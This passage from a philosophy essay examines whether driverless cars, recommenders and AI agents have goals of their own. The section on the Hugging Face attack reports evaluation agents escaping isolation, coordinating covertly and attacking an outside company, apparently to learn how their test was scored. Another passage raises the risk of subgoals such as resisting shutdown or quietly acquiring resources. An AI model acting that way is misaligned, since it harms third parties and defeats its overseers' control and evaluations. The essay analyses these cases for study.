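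Dennett's method can distinguish the car's goals from the passenger's. Suppose the shop has closed down. An observer who thinks the car's goal is to get food will expect it to look for another shop. But a car that only drives to its destination will stop outside the empty building, as expected by an observer who thinks its goal is to reach that address. The passenger then chooses a different shop, so the goal of getting food predicts what the passenger and car do together. By Dennett's standard, the car has the goals of reaching the address and avoiding collisions, and only the passenger, or the two together, has the goal of getting food. Anscombe's question produced almost the same division.

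In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) object that an instrumentalist version of Dennett's view makes an artefact's agency depend on an observer who treats it as an agent. They want to say that some machines are agents whatever observers think. They also reject what they call the threshold model, on which something either meets a fixed set of conditions for agency or is not an agent at all. One version, which they attribute to the philosopher Kenneth Himma, requires consciousness, and another requires rational thought. They argue that such conditions leave the status of human infants, dolphins and bonobos unclear and make it harder to describe what machines do.

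They propose kinds and degrees of agency instead of a threshold. A self-driving car may have a lot of agency on a motorway and less in a crowded city centre, where it copes less well. It may have almost none in social matters. Pedestrians on a narrow street in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass, but this could alarm people in San Francisco. A car that steers well but can't adapt to such expectations has little social agency.

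Symons and Abumusab argue that chatbots have a minimal kind of agency because they have an identity that others in a conversation can pick out, adjust their replies from within, and do so according to rules. They expect the objection that a real conversation needs two agents, so nobody really converses with a chatbot. They reply that this assumes what it is supposed to show, and that it is more sensible to start from the fact that some sort of conversation is going on.

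Their proposal affects which questions about the car should be settled first. They agree with Nyholm that a car's agency is best understood as occurring in collaboration with people. But they point out that describing a collaboration requires first saying what each party contributes. If a Tesla crashes on autopilot, an investigator has to separate the car's decisions from the driver's to decide how much to blame the driver and how much to blame the developers.

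That is a good reason to describe the car's behaviour separately, but a weaker reason to call it action. An engineer investigating a lift accident can also separate what the control system did from what the passengers did without calling the lift an agent. Symons and Abumusab could reply that the lift has agency to a very low degree. Their disagreement with someone who says it has none may then be about how to use the word "agency".

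### Whether braking for a pedestrian needs a passenger

The trip to the shop doesn't explain everything the car does on the way. Changing lane is a means to getting there, but braking for a pedestrian only delays the arrival. So the braking isn't one of the steps that lead from turning the wheel to getting the groceries, and it needs its own answer to "Why?" The obvious answer is that the car braked so as not to hit the pedestrian, which mentions her but nobody in the car.

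One way to check this answer comes from a view described by Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, on which facts about what someone would have done show which goal they acted on. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it hadn't been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. The car would have braked in the same way if the passenger had chosen the cinema, but not if the crossing had been empty. It would also have braked with nobody inside, on its way to pick someone up. The passenger's wish for food explains why the car was on that street, but not why it braked.

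Braking is part of driving, and driving means going somewhere, so a defender of the argument might answer that without a trip the pedestrian would have nothing to interrupt. But this shows only that the car must have had some destination. An observer can understand why it braked without knowing what the destination was, just as anyone who sees a woman step aside for a man with a pram understands why, whether or not they know she is walking to the chemist.

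An observer who knows about traffic can understand why a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian without considering the passenger's aims. Giving way to pedestrians is a practice, and its point is to let people cross the road without injury. So even if behaviour gets its point from a practice, the machine's user need not be pursuing anything in that practice.

This still doesn't prove that the car acts. Premise 1 gives a condition that all actions meet, but other things may meet it too. Symons and Abumusab describe an anti-lock braking system, which detects when a wheel is about to lock and releases and reapplies the brake faster than a driver could consciously follow. One can say that it releases the brake to keep the wheel turning, so that the driver can steer. Yet most people would hesitate to say that the brakes of an ordinary car perform actions, and Symons and Abumusab say that the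 system extends or supplements the driver's agency. Likewise, a heart beats to circulate the blood, but nobody counts heartbeats as actions.

Some philosophers would add that the goal has to guide the behaviour. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally, because the desire did not guide his hands. The car's braking meets this condition, since the software keeps correcting it as the pedestrian hurries or turns back. The anti-lock system also corrects itself, however, so guidance can't be all that separates action from regulation. One remaining difference is that the anti-lock system has one kind of response to one kind of problem, while the car can wait, slow down or steer around someone, depending on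 what else is on the road.

So premise 1 rules out too little to support the argument about users. It gives good grounds for denying that the car, taken alone, goes shopping, but not for denying that it brakes for pedestrians, because the braking makes sense without the passenger. On Anscombe's account this is normal, since the same event can be intentional under one description and not under another. A critic can still say that the goal of not hitting people was never the car's own, but that is a different objection, and someone other than the passenger gave the car that goal.

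### How people explain what machines do

Psychologists have tested whether people see purposes in the behaviour of driverless cars. In *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018) showed 49 people, most of them recruited on a Swedish university campus, pictures of a car in eight situations, each with a short description. In half of them, the car was giving way to someone, such as a pedestrian. Twenty-six participants saw a driver at the wheel, and the other 23 saw an empty driver's seat. Participants rated how intentional the car's behaviour was on a seven-point scale, then how plausible seven kinds of cause were, including a conscious goal.

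Participants' average rating for intentionality was 4.32 for the car with a driver and 4.42 for the driverless car, which is not a significant difference. Their ratings of causes were also similar. Only three of the 56 combinations of cause and situation differed significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce, although one of the three differences was large. Participants rated negative behaviour as more intentional in the driverless car (3.71) than in the car with a driver (2.97).

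Participants agreed with one another less about the driverless car than about the car with a driver. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings of intentionality scored 0.96 with a driver and 0.80 without one. Their judgements of whether someone or something around the car had caused its behaviour showed moderate agreement with a driver (0.64) and none without one (−0.10). These estimates are very uncertain because the groups were so small, but they suggest that people can understand the car differently even when their average ratings are similar.

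The design also makes the similarity hard to interpret. Both groups answered questions about "the car's behavior", so those who saw a driver may have rated the driver instead. Only 17 of the 23 people in the driverless group said they had noticed that nobody was driving. Participants who thought a conscious goal was behind the behaviour had no way to say whose goal it was.

*People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports two surveys. In the first, 54 people explained what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios. In the second, 356 people judged such explanations. They thought explanations that referred to a purpose were significantly better than explanations that referred to what would have happened otherwise. How strongly an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose was the best predictor of how good and how trustworthy they found it, whether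 a person or a computer was driving.

Research on robots has found something similar. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf report that people spontaneously explain what robots do with the same concepts they use for each other, such as beliefs and desires. They cite a 2019 study by de Graaf and Malle, among others. Datteri, who discusses de Graaf and Malle's analysis of the words people use in such explanations, remarks that few researchers have set out to study whether people believe that robots have minds. People who say that a robot "wants" something may mean it literally or may just find it a convenient way to talk.

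These results are some evidence against one version of the argument about users, which says that a driverless car's behaviour has a point only through its user. It would have supported this claim if people could make no sense of the behaviour until they heard about the passenger, but participants in these experiments seem to have found purposes in it quite easily. However, the purpose they saw might belong to the engineers, so they could have found one even if the car is not an agent.

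People also ascribe mental states to machines that lack them. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a person distracts a robot called Pepper and moves a ball from under one cup to another. Of these, 19% attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf point out that robots arguably have no working model of other minds and so cannot form such a belief. The viewers who ascribed it were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later task.

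Companies can make such mistakes more common. Symons and Abumusab expect commercial pressure to produce systems that exploit human psychology in ways that are hard to detect, and they conclude that common sense will be a poor guide to which machines are agents. A more useful experiment for the argument about users would vary what participants know about the passenger. Researchers could tell some participants where the passenger is going and why, tell others that the car is empty, and then ask both groups why the car braked and why it stopped outside the shop. If Anscombe's question divides the trip in the right place, the information should substantially change how participants explain the stop outside the shop, but hardly change how they explain the braking.

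## Whether a goal given by someone else can be a system's own

According to premise 2, an AI system's behaviour has a point only through a goal that a human sets when starting it. This is a claim about where the goal came from, but the argument about users also needs the goal to belong to the human and not to the system. That doesn't follow, since people often adopt goals from others. A girl may learn the violin because her mother insists on it, but the girl is still the one trying to play the scale. A defender of premise 2 has to explain why a machine can't have a goal in the same way.

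### Popa's mental-health monitor

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that an account of an AI system's agency has to include the goals of the people behind it. Her main example is software that monitors a patient's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs from what the patient tells it and can suggest a helpline. When the information is ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the patient accordingly. Popa thinks the workings of the software can't by themselves explain this caution, which makes sense only because the designers want to encourage people to seek help.

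The software may form subgoals, such as getting this patient to call someone tonight, but for Popa these only serve the goal the designers set. She contrasts this with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction belong to a biological framework and not to a research programme. Even if scientists built artificial organisms that could reproduce, she would explain the organisms' reproduction by the aims of the project. The scientists might, for instance, have found breeding cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

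Popa ascribes minimal agency to the more adaptable AI systems, although the title of her paper suggests that AI systems are not agents. She adopts the minimal account by Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires an agent to act according to a goal or norm, and she lets a norm set by designers meet this condition. She still holds that "the goal does not belong to the AI itself". Figà-Talamanca follows her in saying that the goals come from people, but goes further by denying that present systems meet Barandiaran's account.

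Popa does deny that AI systems are morally responsible. In one of her examples, a robot toy learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Running around may serve the toy's purpose of entertaining the child, but its designers should also have made sure it was safe. In another, the monitor decides too early that a patient has recovered, and the patient falls ill again. Popa would look for the fault in the programming and training, and perhaps also in the judgement of the medical staff who thought the software suitable for this patient. The computations inside such a system are often too complicated to follow, but investigators can understand its intended goal and compare that goal with what the system did.

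This is a good reason to ask about the designers' goals after an accident, but it doesn't show that the system has no goals. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to call a doctor whenever a patient's answers are unclear, because it prefers false alarms to missed emergencies. A nurse who doesn't know the reason for the rule still calls the doctor to get help for the patient. That purpose explains the call, even though the hospital's purpose explains the rule behind it. The monitor's advice could likewise have two explanations, one based on its designers' goals and one based on its own. Popa shows that people need the first, but she doesn't separately argue that the monitor lacks goals of its own.

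### Goals implanted by manipulation

In 2019, the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued that robots can never be morally responsible, however advanced they become. They relied on Alfred Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends partly on how that person came to have their values. Mele imagined two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works hard because she has come to value her work above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Her dean then hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values, and she begins to work as hard as Ann and just as happily. Mele judged that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, even though they now have similar states of mind.

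Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineers do to a robot roughly what the brainwashers did to Beth. The robot may favour some outcomes over others, but only because someone programmed it to. Learning doesn't change this, in their view, because whatever the robot later comes to favour traces back to its original design. They conclude that its goals are not authentic and that it is not responsible for what it does in pursuing them.

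If the comparison with Beth is right, it counts against the conclusion that the robot does not act. Beth still writes her papers. Her colleagues might give her less credit for them, but they wouldn't say the dean wrote them. An implanted goal can make an agent less autonomous, and perhaps less responsible, without making it any less an agent.

Engineering is also probably not manipulation in Mele's sense. He objected to what happened to Beth because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to examine and control her own values. A robot that engineers are building for the first time has no such ability to bypass, just as a newborn baby has none. Mele later described a case closer to the robot's, in which a goddess assembles a human zygote so that the man who grows from it will do a particular thing thirty years later. Philosophers disagree about whether the man is responsible for doing it, but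 it is a premise of the example that he does it.

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion without comparing design to manipulation. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward function, which determines how much each outcome is worth, has to be in place before learning starts. Sripada imagines a learner whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes. It may end up with grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but otherwise it will always choose the cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes, because it only learns which actions do best by the ranking it already has. Sripada argues that if the ranking favours harmful outcomes, the learner is not responsible for the harm.

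Sripada considers several ways to make the learner truly responsible. Making some choices random would only make it less predictable. Letting it choose among reward functions would require a higher-order reward function, which someone would also have to supply. But Sripada also thinks it plausible that people are reinforcement learners whose reward functions come from biology. For example, a man may love a football team because he watched its games with his father as a child, but Sripada thinks this attachment still rests on an inborn liking for company. If people do work this way, his argument implies that they are not truly responsible either. He leaves whether they do as an open empirical question, and he calls the learner an agent throughout.

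Hakli and Mäkelä, Popa, and Sripada all argue that a system lacks responsibility if its goals are given to it. Rehak argues that such a system also lacks agency, because an agent must have an intention of its own and an AI system's "intentions" are set from outside.

### Couriers, soldiers and sheepdogs

A courier who takes a parcel to an address that a dispatcher chose is acting, and so is a soldier who guards a bridge because an officer ordered it. If people could not act on goals that others assigned, most of what they do at work would not count as action.

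One reply is that the courier took on the goal for a further reason, such as earning wages, while the car has no further reason for going to the grocery store. But the courier wants the wages to buy food, among other things, and his reasons eventually lead back to needs he didn't choose, which evolution gave him. So if a goal can be someone's own only when it rests on something they chose, the courier's goals may not be his own either.

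Popa's contrast between organisms and machines suggests a better reply. Evolution is not a person with purposes, so there is nobody else the courier's hunger could belong to, whereas someone gave the car its goals. But some animals' goals also owe a great deal to someone's purposes. Farmers bred border collies to herd sheep, and an untrained young collie may try to round up ducks or children. The farmers' purposes explain the urge, but the collie is still the one trying to corner the ducks.

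Perhaps the courier's ability to refuse is what matters. He can hand back the parcel, and the soldier can desert, though the punishment may be severe. But chatbots also decline some requests, and the validation layer in Waymo's design blocks trajectories that break traffic law. Objecting that these are not real refusals because engineers built them in brings back the question of where the behaviour came from, which the ability to refuse was supposed to settle.

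A more demanding kind of refusal requires judging that one ought not to do what one was told. Chai and Railton report that at about age three or four, children in a range of cultures begin to resist adults' requests they see as harmful or unfair. A younger child who fetches a cup when asked is already acting, so this ability can't be necessary for action. The ability matters more for responsibility, since it seems unfair to blame someone who could not have seen a reason to refuse. But philosophers disagree about whether a person must have been able to do otherwise to be responsible.

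Another reply is that couriers, soldiers and collies have a good of their own. Things can go well or badly for them, whereas nothing is good or bad for the car. This seems to be a real difference and is the best reason for treating the car unlike the courier, but it is unclear why it should matter here. An agent's goal need not serve its own good, since a soldier may die holding the bridge and a bee may die defending its hive. The reply must therefore be that only something with a good of its own can have any goals, even ones that harm it.

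Someone who ties agency to self-maintenance, as Barandiaran and colleagues do, can accept this. On that view, the car is not an agent, because it does not maintain itself, and this would be true even if it had started the trip without a passenger. An organism would still be an agent if someone else had set it going. The view therefore leads to the strong conclusion without premise 2.

Companies are a harder case. Chai and Railton point out that a company can outlive its members, own property that belongs to none of them and pursue its own goals, although it has no unified mind. Its founders gave it its original purpose. A critic can answer that a company, unlike a car, works through people who have goals of their own. The example still makes it difficult to deny that an agent can owe its purpose to its creators.

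### How learning could give a system goals

Hakli and Mäkelä use a machine's history to argue that its goals are not authentic. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks the right kind of history gives a machine its goals. He starts with the heart. Natural selection preserved hearts because they pump blood, so a heart can do that job well or badly. The heart has a function but is not an agent. An agent has goals, which set a standard for what the whole system does.

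Butlin takes his first condition from Dretske, who counts behaviour as action if the system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state that indicates something about its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets the condition. So does AlexNet, a program from 2012 that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It learned to produce the label "panda" in response to an internal pattern because that pattern correlates with pictures of pandas. Butlin thinks this shows that the condition is too weak, because AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

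He compares AlexNet with a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games. AlexNet received the correct label after each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. The Atari system was never given the correct move. It received only the screen and the change in the score, and each move affected what appeared on the screen next. To do well, it had to learn to make moves that earned no points immediately but led to points later.

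It did this by estimating a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and correcting the estimate after each move in proportion to an error:

error = *R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the system is playing a game in which it can either take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by half the error. When it first takes the treasure, the error is 10, so its estimate for that move rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. That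 is already more than the coin is worth, and after many games it approaches 9. The system now opens the door because doing so leads to the treasure.

Butlin argues that something is an agent if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, and if that learning was sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs and so help it do well over a whole episode. He does not require the system to have chosen what counts as doing well. The makers of the Atari games decided how to award points, but a system that learned to win those games is still an agent on his account.

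This standard has some odd consequences. If engineers trained a second system to copy the game player's moves, by showing it the right move for each screen, it would play identically but would not be an agent. Likewise, a driverless car trained only to imitate human drivers would not be an agent, while one that learned by trial and error in a simulator could be, even if the two drove in exactly the same way. Mele's judgement about Ann and Beth has the same form, so Hakli and Mäkelä cannot easily object to it.

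Butlin's account also divides recommenders. One that only learns to predict how viewers will respond to each video resembles AlexNet, and is not an agent. A recommender is much closer to the game player if it learns from whole months of viewing that showing a certain video today makes people watch more next week. So the recommender with the best claim to be an agent is one that has learned to change what its viewers will want. Its goal would be long-term viewing, and that goal would not have come from its viewers.

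Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict the next word of a text are not agents, because their predictions do not affect what they see next in training. He noted that developers were already using reinforcement learning to improve some language models. By 2026, Sripada was describing reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems, including language models that reason step by step.

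### Five dimensions of agency

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, would not ask for a single verdict on the car or the recommender. He describes a system's agency by a profile with five dimensions. Dung scores neither machine, but his criteria suggest something like this:

| Dimension | What raises the score | Driverless car | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite disturbances; comparing the expected value of options | Fairly high | At least minimal, since it compares options by expected viewing |
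| Autonomy | Starting and continuing without a prompt; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Medium: it needs a destination, then continues by itself | Low in starting, higher in learning |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's help | Fairly high, though people monitor it | None if it only displays a list; low if it plays the next video |
| Planning | Having learned to take steps for the sake of later results | Some, depending on how it learned | None if it ranks one video at a time; some if it learned from long-term viewing |
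| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons | Little or none | None |

Dung says that one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, the car would probably have more agency than a simple recommender, but it might not have more than one that had learned to increase viewing over months, because that recommender could be better at planning.

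None of the dimensions is defined by who set the goal. Dung intends this because he wants an account of agency to be "origin-neutral", so that it can cover systems that did not evolve. But he defends origin-neutrality on the grounds that it is useful for comparing people, animals and machines. A defender of premise 2 could agree that the comparisons are useful and still think that where a goal came from determines whose it is. Dung himself takes origins into account when he discusses autonomy, because he thinks that a system with a lot of built-in knowledge is still largely under its designer's control. A cat scores high on autonomy because it acquires new preferences over its life.

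Chai and Railton also think that a system can be an agent without choosing its own ends. They describe a user who asks an assistant to buy a cinema ticket. Without further instructions, the assistant looks up showtimes, reads reviews, considers which films the user has liked and buys the ticket. The user wanted to see a film but may never have thought about reading reviews.

Usually the user would approve of such steps, but Chai and Railton warn that a system could also form subgoals such as preventing people from switching it off or quietly acquiring resources for itself. These would still serve the assigned goal, but they might horrify the person who assigned it. Two events in 2026 show how much a system's subgoals can differ from its user's wishes.

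### Eleven days of work on Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running programs written in JavaScript. In July 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, described how many AI agents had ported it, meaning they rewrote it to work in a new language or setting. The work took eleven days. One engineer started it and supervised the agents.

The engineer started the port and could decide whether the result was good enough, while the agents did the intermediate work. Any port involves many small goals that nobody could fully list in advance, such as finding out why a test fails or making two components fit together. Each has a point because someone wanted Bun ported, and fixing a failing test brings the port closer to completion. This makes the port a better example for premise 2 than the car's braking, which only delays the passenger's arrival.

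It makes little difference that the work took eleven days. A longer task can have more subgoals, but they can all come from the same request. The port is therefore good evidence that an assigned goal can give a purpose to a very large amount of work by AI systems. It is not evidence that the agents had no goals, because a team of hired programmers would also have been working toward the engineer's goal. A programmer who spends a day looking for a bug is trying to find it, even if someone else wanted the software.

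### The attack on Hugging Face

The other event is harder to fit with premise 2. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and moved to contain them. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

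METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation was scored, not stealing the answers.

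OpenAI's staff had started the evaluation and set the tasks. The agents set up a way to cooperate, chose a target outside the test and attacked it. If METR is right about the motive, the attack still served something connected with the assignment, since an agent would have little need to understand the scoring if nobody were going to score it. Popa could therefore call the attack a subgoal and say that the design had failed to protect other norms, as with the toy that injured the child. That seems a sensible way to think about OpenAI's responsibility.

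It is less convincing as an account of the attack's purpose. The evaluators wanted to find out what the agents could do, and an agent that works out how the scoring operates makes the result less informative. A student who breaks into a school office to find out how an exam will be marked would have no reason to do so without the exam, but the purpose of the break-in is not the school's. OpenAI's goal likewise helps explain why the agents had a reason to attack, but the attack did nothing to serve that goal.

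Premise 2, that behaviour has its point "through" a human goal, can mean two things. It may mean that the system would have had no goal to pursue if a human had not set one. Nothing in METR's findings refutes that. Or it may mean that the system's behaviour serves the human's goal and gets its point from that goal, which is true of the port of Bun but not of the attack. The argument about users needs the second, stronger meaning, because under premise 4 agency belongs to whatever the point belongs to. If the attack had a point that no human shared, premise 4 gives no reason to attribute the agency in it to a human.

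The attack seems to have had a purpose, unlike a car's brake failure. Hundreds of agents shared information and worked on one target, and the supposed motive makes sense of what they did. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join in. If their assignments were alike, the assignment alone did not determine whether an agent would take part. The numbers don't show that any of the 500 refused, since they may not have got that far.

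METR's conclusion about the motive is an interpretation, and the reasons an AI system writes down may not be what produced its behaviour. Even if the conclusion is correct, it does not show that the agents were conscious or responsible. At least until OpenAI contained the agents, the case would come close to those Nyholm set aside, in which people have lost control of a machine and can no longer count as collaborating with it.

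Dung suggests that evidence about goals could come from outcome devaluation experiments, which psychologists use to test what an animal's behaviour is for. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make that food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat now presses less, it was pressing to get the food, and if it carries on as before, it was pressing out of habit. Researchers could run a similar test on AI agents in a sealed simulation by announcing halfway through that nobody will score the task. Agents that then stopped trying to reach the scoring system would have been pursuing it only for the sake of the assignment. If they kept finding new ways to reach it, neither habit nor the goal that people had given them would explain this well.

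## Whether the initiator is the user, the maker or the platform

According to premise 3, a machine's behaviour gets its purpose from its user's goal. This seems true of a driverless car, at least insofar as the passenger chooses the shop. It fits a video app less well, because the company chose what the recommender maximises, and maximising that may not be good for the viewer.

### Two ways to rank the same videos

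The core objective of most recommenders is some form of engagement, such as shares or watch time, although they also use other signals, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022). In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe this as optimising for revealed preferences. If someone watches a video to the end, the software treats that as a sign they wanted to see it. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked.

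Suppose an app has four videos to choose from and has predicted how long a viewer would watch each one. The viewer has also told the app whether they want to see videos like these, and the app scores the answers as Milli and colleagues did, with 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no".

| Video | Predicted minutes watched | Viewer's answer | Place by minutes | Place by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
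| Two celebrities quarrelling | 14 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Documentary about volcanoes | 11 | 1 | 2 | Joint 1 |
| Football highlights | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| How to mend a dripping tap | 3 | 1 | 4 | Joint 1 |

If the app plays the top video automatically, the viewer gets the quarrel under one rule, and the documentary or the tap under the other. The company could also combine the two:

score = predicted minutes + *w* × answer

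Here *w* is the number of minutes of viewing that the company counts a "yes" as worth. If *w* is 1, the quarrel still beats the documentary, by 13 to 12. If *w* is 2, the documentary wins by 13 to 12. The video about the tap beats the quarrel only if *w* is more than 5.5. The viewer wants the same things in every case, but the company decides how much they count by choosing *w*.

When the app ranks by minutes alone, it puts the quarrel first because the company wants the viewer to keep watching, even though the viewer has said they don't want to see it. The company's goals explain the order and the viewer's don't, so if this ranking is part of anyone's action, it is part of the company's. When the app ranks by the viewer's answers, the viewer's wishes do explain the order, much as the passenger's wish for groceries explains the car's destination. The company still chose to use the answers,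 but a restaurant also chooses to cook what its customers order, and the customer is still the one ordering the soup. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for one ranking and implausible for the other, even though the same software could produce both.

A defender of premise 3 might reply that a viewer who watches a quarrel for 14 minutes must have wanted to, whatever they said beforehand. But, as Crook points out in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, if everything people do without coercion counts as what they prefer, then nobody can ever act against their own interests. On that view, even a person who meant to go to bed at eleven and is still watching at two is doing what they prefer.

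### How often the two rankings conflict

The conflict is usually less sharp than in the example. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) in the United States. For each participant, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and they also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

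Overall, users rated the tweets that Twitter had selected slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). But they rated Twitter's selected political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when it uses this ranking. So the company's goal and the users' stated wishes mostly agreed, except on political tweets.

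Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. A feed that does what its users ask may therefore also shelter them from disagreement. Premise 3 is about whose goal explains the ranking, whether or not that goal is good.

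These results come from two weeks and a small pool of tweets. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They could have switched to a feed of the most recent tweets. But just as choosing a newspaper doesn't make a reader its editor, those who kept the ranked feed didn't necessarily adopt its goal.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports on 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from less reliable sources. They blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. When they chose posts for an imaginary person, they produced feeds that they found more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. The study excluded people who showed no gap, so it can't establish how common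 the gap is. It does show that some viewers, when asked, don't see what a feed's ranking favours as their own priorities.

Developers could make viewers more like passengers. *Compass* (2026) describes tools that let people adjust their feeds with sliders or say in ordinary language what they want to see. Most of these tools are on a separate settings screen, and building a feed from scratch takes a lot of effort. If someone types "nothing about celebrities tonight" and the app filters them out, the viewer's goal explains what is missing from the feed, though the company's goal may still explain the order of what remains.

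### Crook on recommenders and digital addiction

Crook argues that a recommender can work against what a viewer wants, and that people are badly placed to notice when it does. His example is a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the time people spend watching. It pursues this goal effectively and adapts to each viewer, but it has no body that moves around, does nothing until a user prompts it, and can't reflect on its goals.

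Crook thinks people recognise agents largely by features this system lacks. A runner who meets a growling dog sees that it may have plans, and slows down or takes another path. A list of videos doesn't prompt the same caution, although the system behind it learns quickly and is good at getting what it was trained to get. Viewers may therefore fail to protect their own goals when they use it.

He calls one system adversarial to another if it behaves as though it were maximising a quantity that depends on the other system acting against its own higher-order goals. A person's higher-order goals are those chosen on reflection, such as staying healthy or doing well at work. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a recommender can be adversarial to a viewer even if nobody at the company wishes the viewer harm and the software has no representation of the viewer's health.

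Crook then sets four conditions for saying that a system's mixture of features helps explain a harm, and applies them to digital addiction:

- The person is harmed by acting against their higher-order goals. Many people report spending more time on such platforms than they would like.
- The system is adversarial to the person. Platforms that live on advertising need people's attention, and their recommenders behave as though they were maximising time spent.
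- The harm depends on the system's agent-like abilities. Crook cites a 2018 study by Hasan and colleagues, which linked the use of recommenders to excessive viewing on video websites.
- The harm depends on the person's not recognising the system as an agent.

Crook calls the last condition the most contentious. In experiments, people respond differently to a system depending on how researchers describe it, but this doesn't show that viewers would watch less if they thought of the recommender as an agent. The evidence for the third condition is also open to doubt, because people who watch a lot see more recommendations.

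Recommenders meet the second condition only some of the time. Watch time goes up by the same amount whether or not the viewer later regrets watching. Someone who plans to spend a free evening watching two hours of documentaries, and does, gives the company what it wants without giving up anything. The same recommender can be adversarial to this viewer the next night, when they have an exam in the morning. Crook's definition allows for this because it makes being adversarial a relation between a system and a person, but it follows that the conflict is not inherent in recommenders.

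When a recommender works against the viewer's own purposes, it is hard to describe it as part of what the viewer is doing. People can defeat their own purposes with their own tools. If someone who has given up smoking lights a cigarette, the lighter is still part of what the smoker does. But no company adjusts the lighter in response to what made the smoker relapse last time. The company behind a recommender does adjust it in response to what kept the viewer watching, and the recommender's persistence serves the company's purpose.

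Crook gives the recommender a low score for autonomy because it only reacts to users. This does not support premise 3, which is about the recommender's goal. A user who opens an app starts the recommender but does not give it that goal.

An older paper, *Computers as Surrogate Agents* by Johnson and Powers, compares computer programs to stockbrokers and lawyers, who pursue their clients' interests and not their own. A client can sue a broker who does the job badly, and Johnson and Powers suggest that computer agents need similar standards. They take the program's client to be its user, whom they define as the person who deployed it. But the company deployed the recommender, so the viewer is more like someone looking round a house with the seller's estate agent. The visitor initiates the tour by phoning the agent, who asks what they like and shows them the rooms they want to see, but the agent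 works for the seller.

### The taxi and its two masters

A driverless taxi serves its passenger much more directly, but the company decides how much room the taxi leaves when it overtakes a cyclist, and lawmakers decide how fast it may go. The company may also send the empty taxi to wait where it expects customers, so the trip has a purpose before any passenger has asked for a ride.

Premise 3 is therefore true of the taxi under some descriptions and false under others. The passenger's goal explains why the taxi is going to the shop, while the company's goals explain why the taxi drives there cautiously. If a passenger in a hurry tells the taxi to ignore the speed limit, it should refuse.

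Software in ordinary cars can also serve the maker at the user's expense. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. On the road, the software let emissions rise to as much as 40 times the legal limit. The driver started the engine and chose where to go, but only the goals of people at Volkswagen explain the cheating.

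### Johnson's designer, artifact and user

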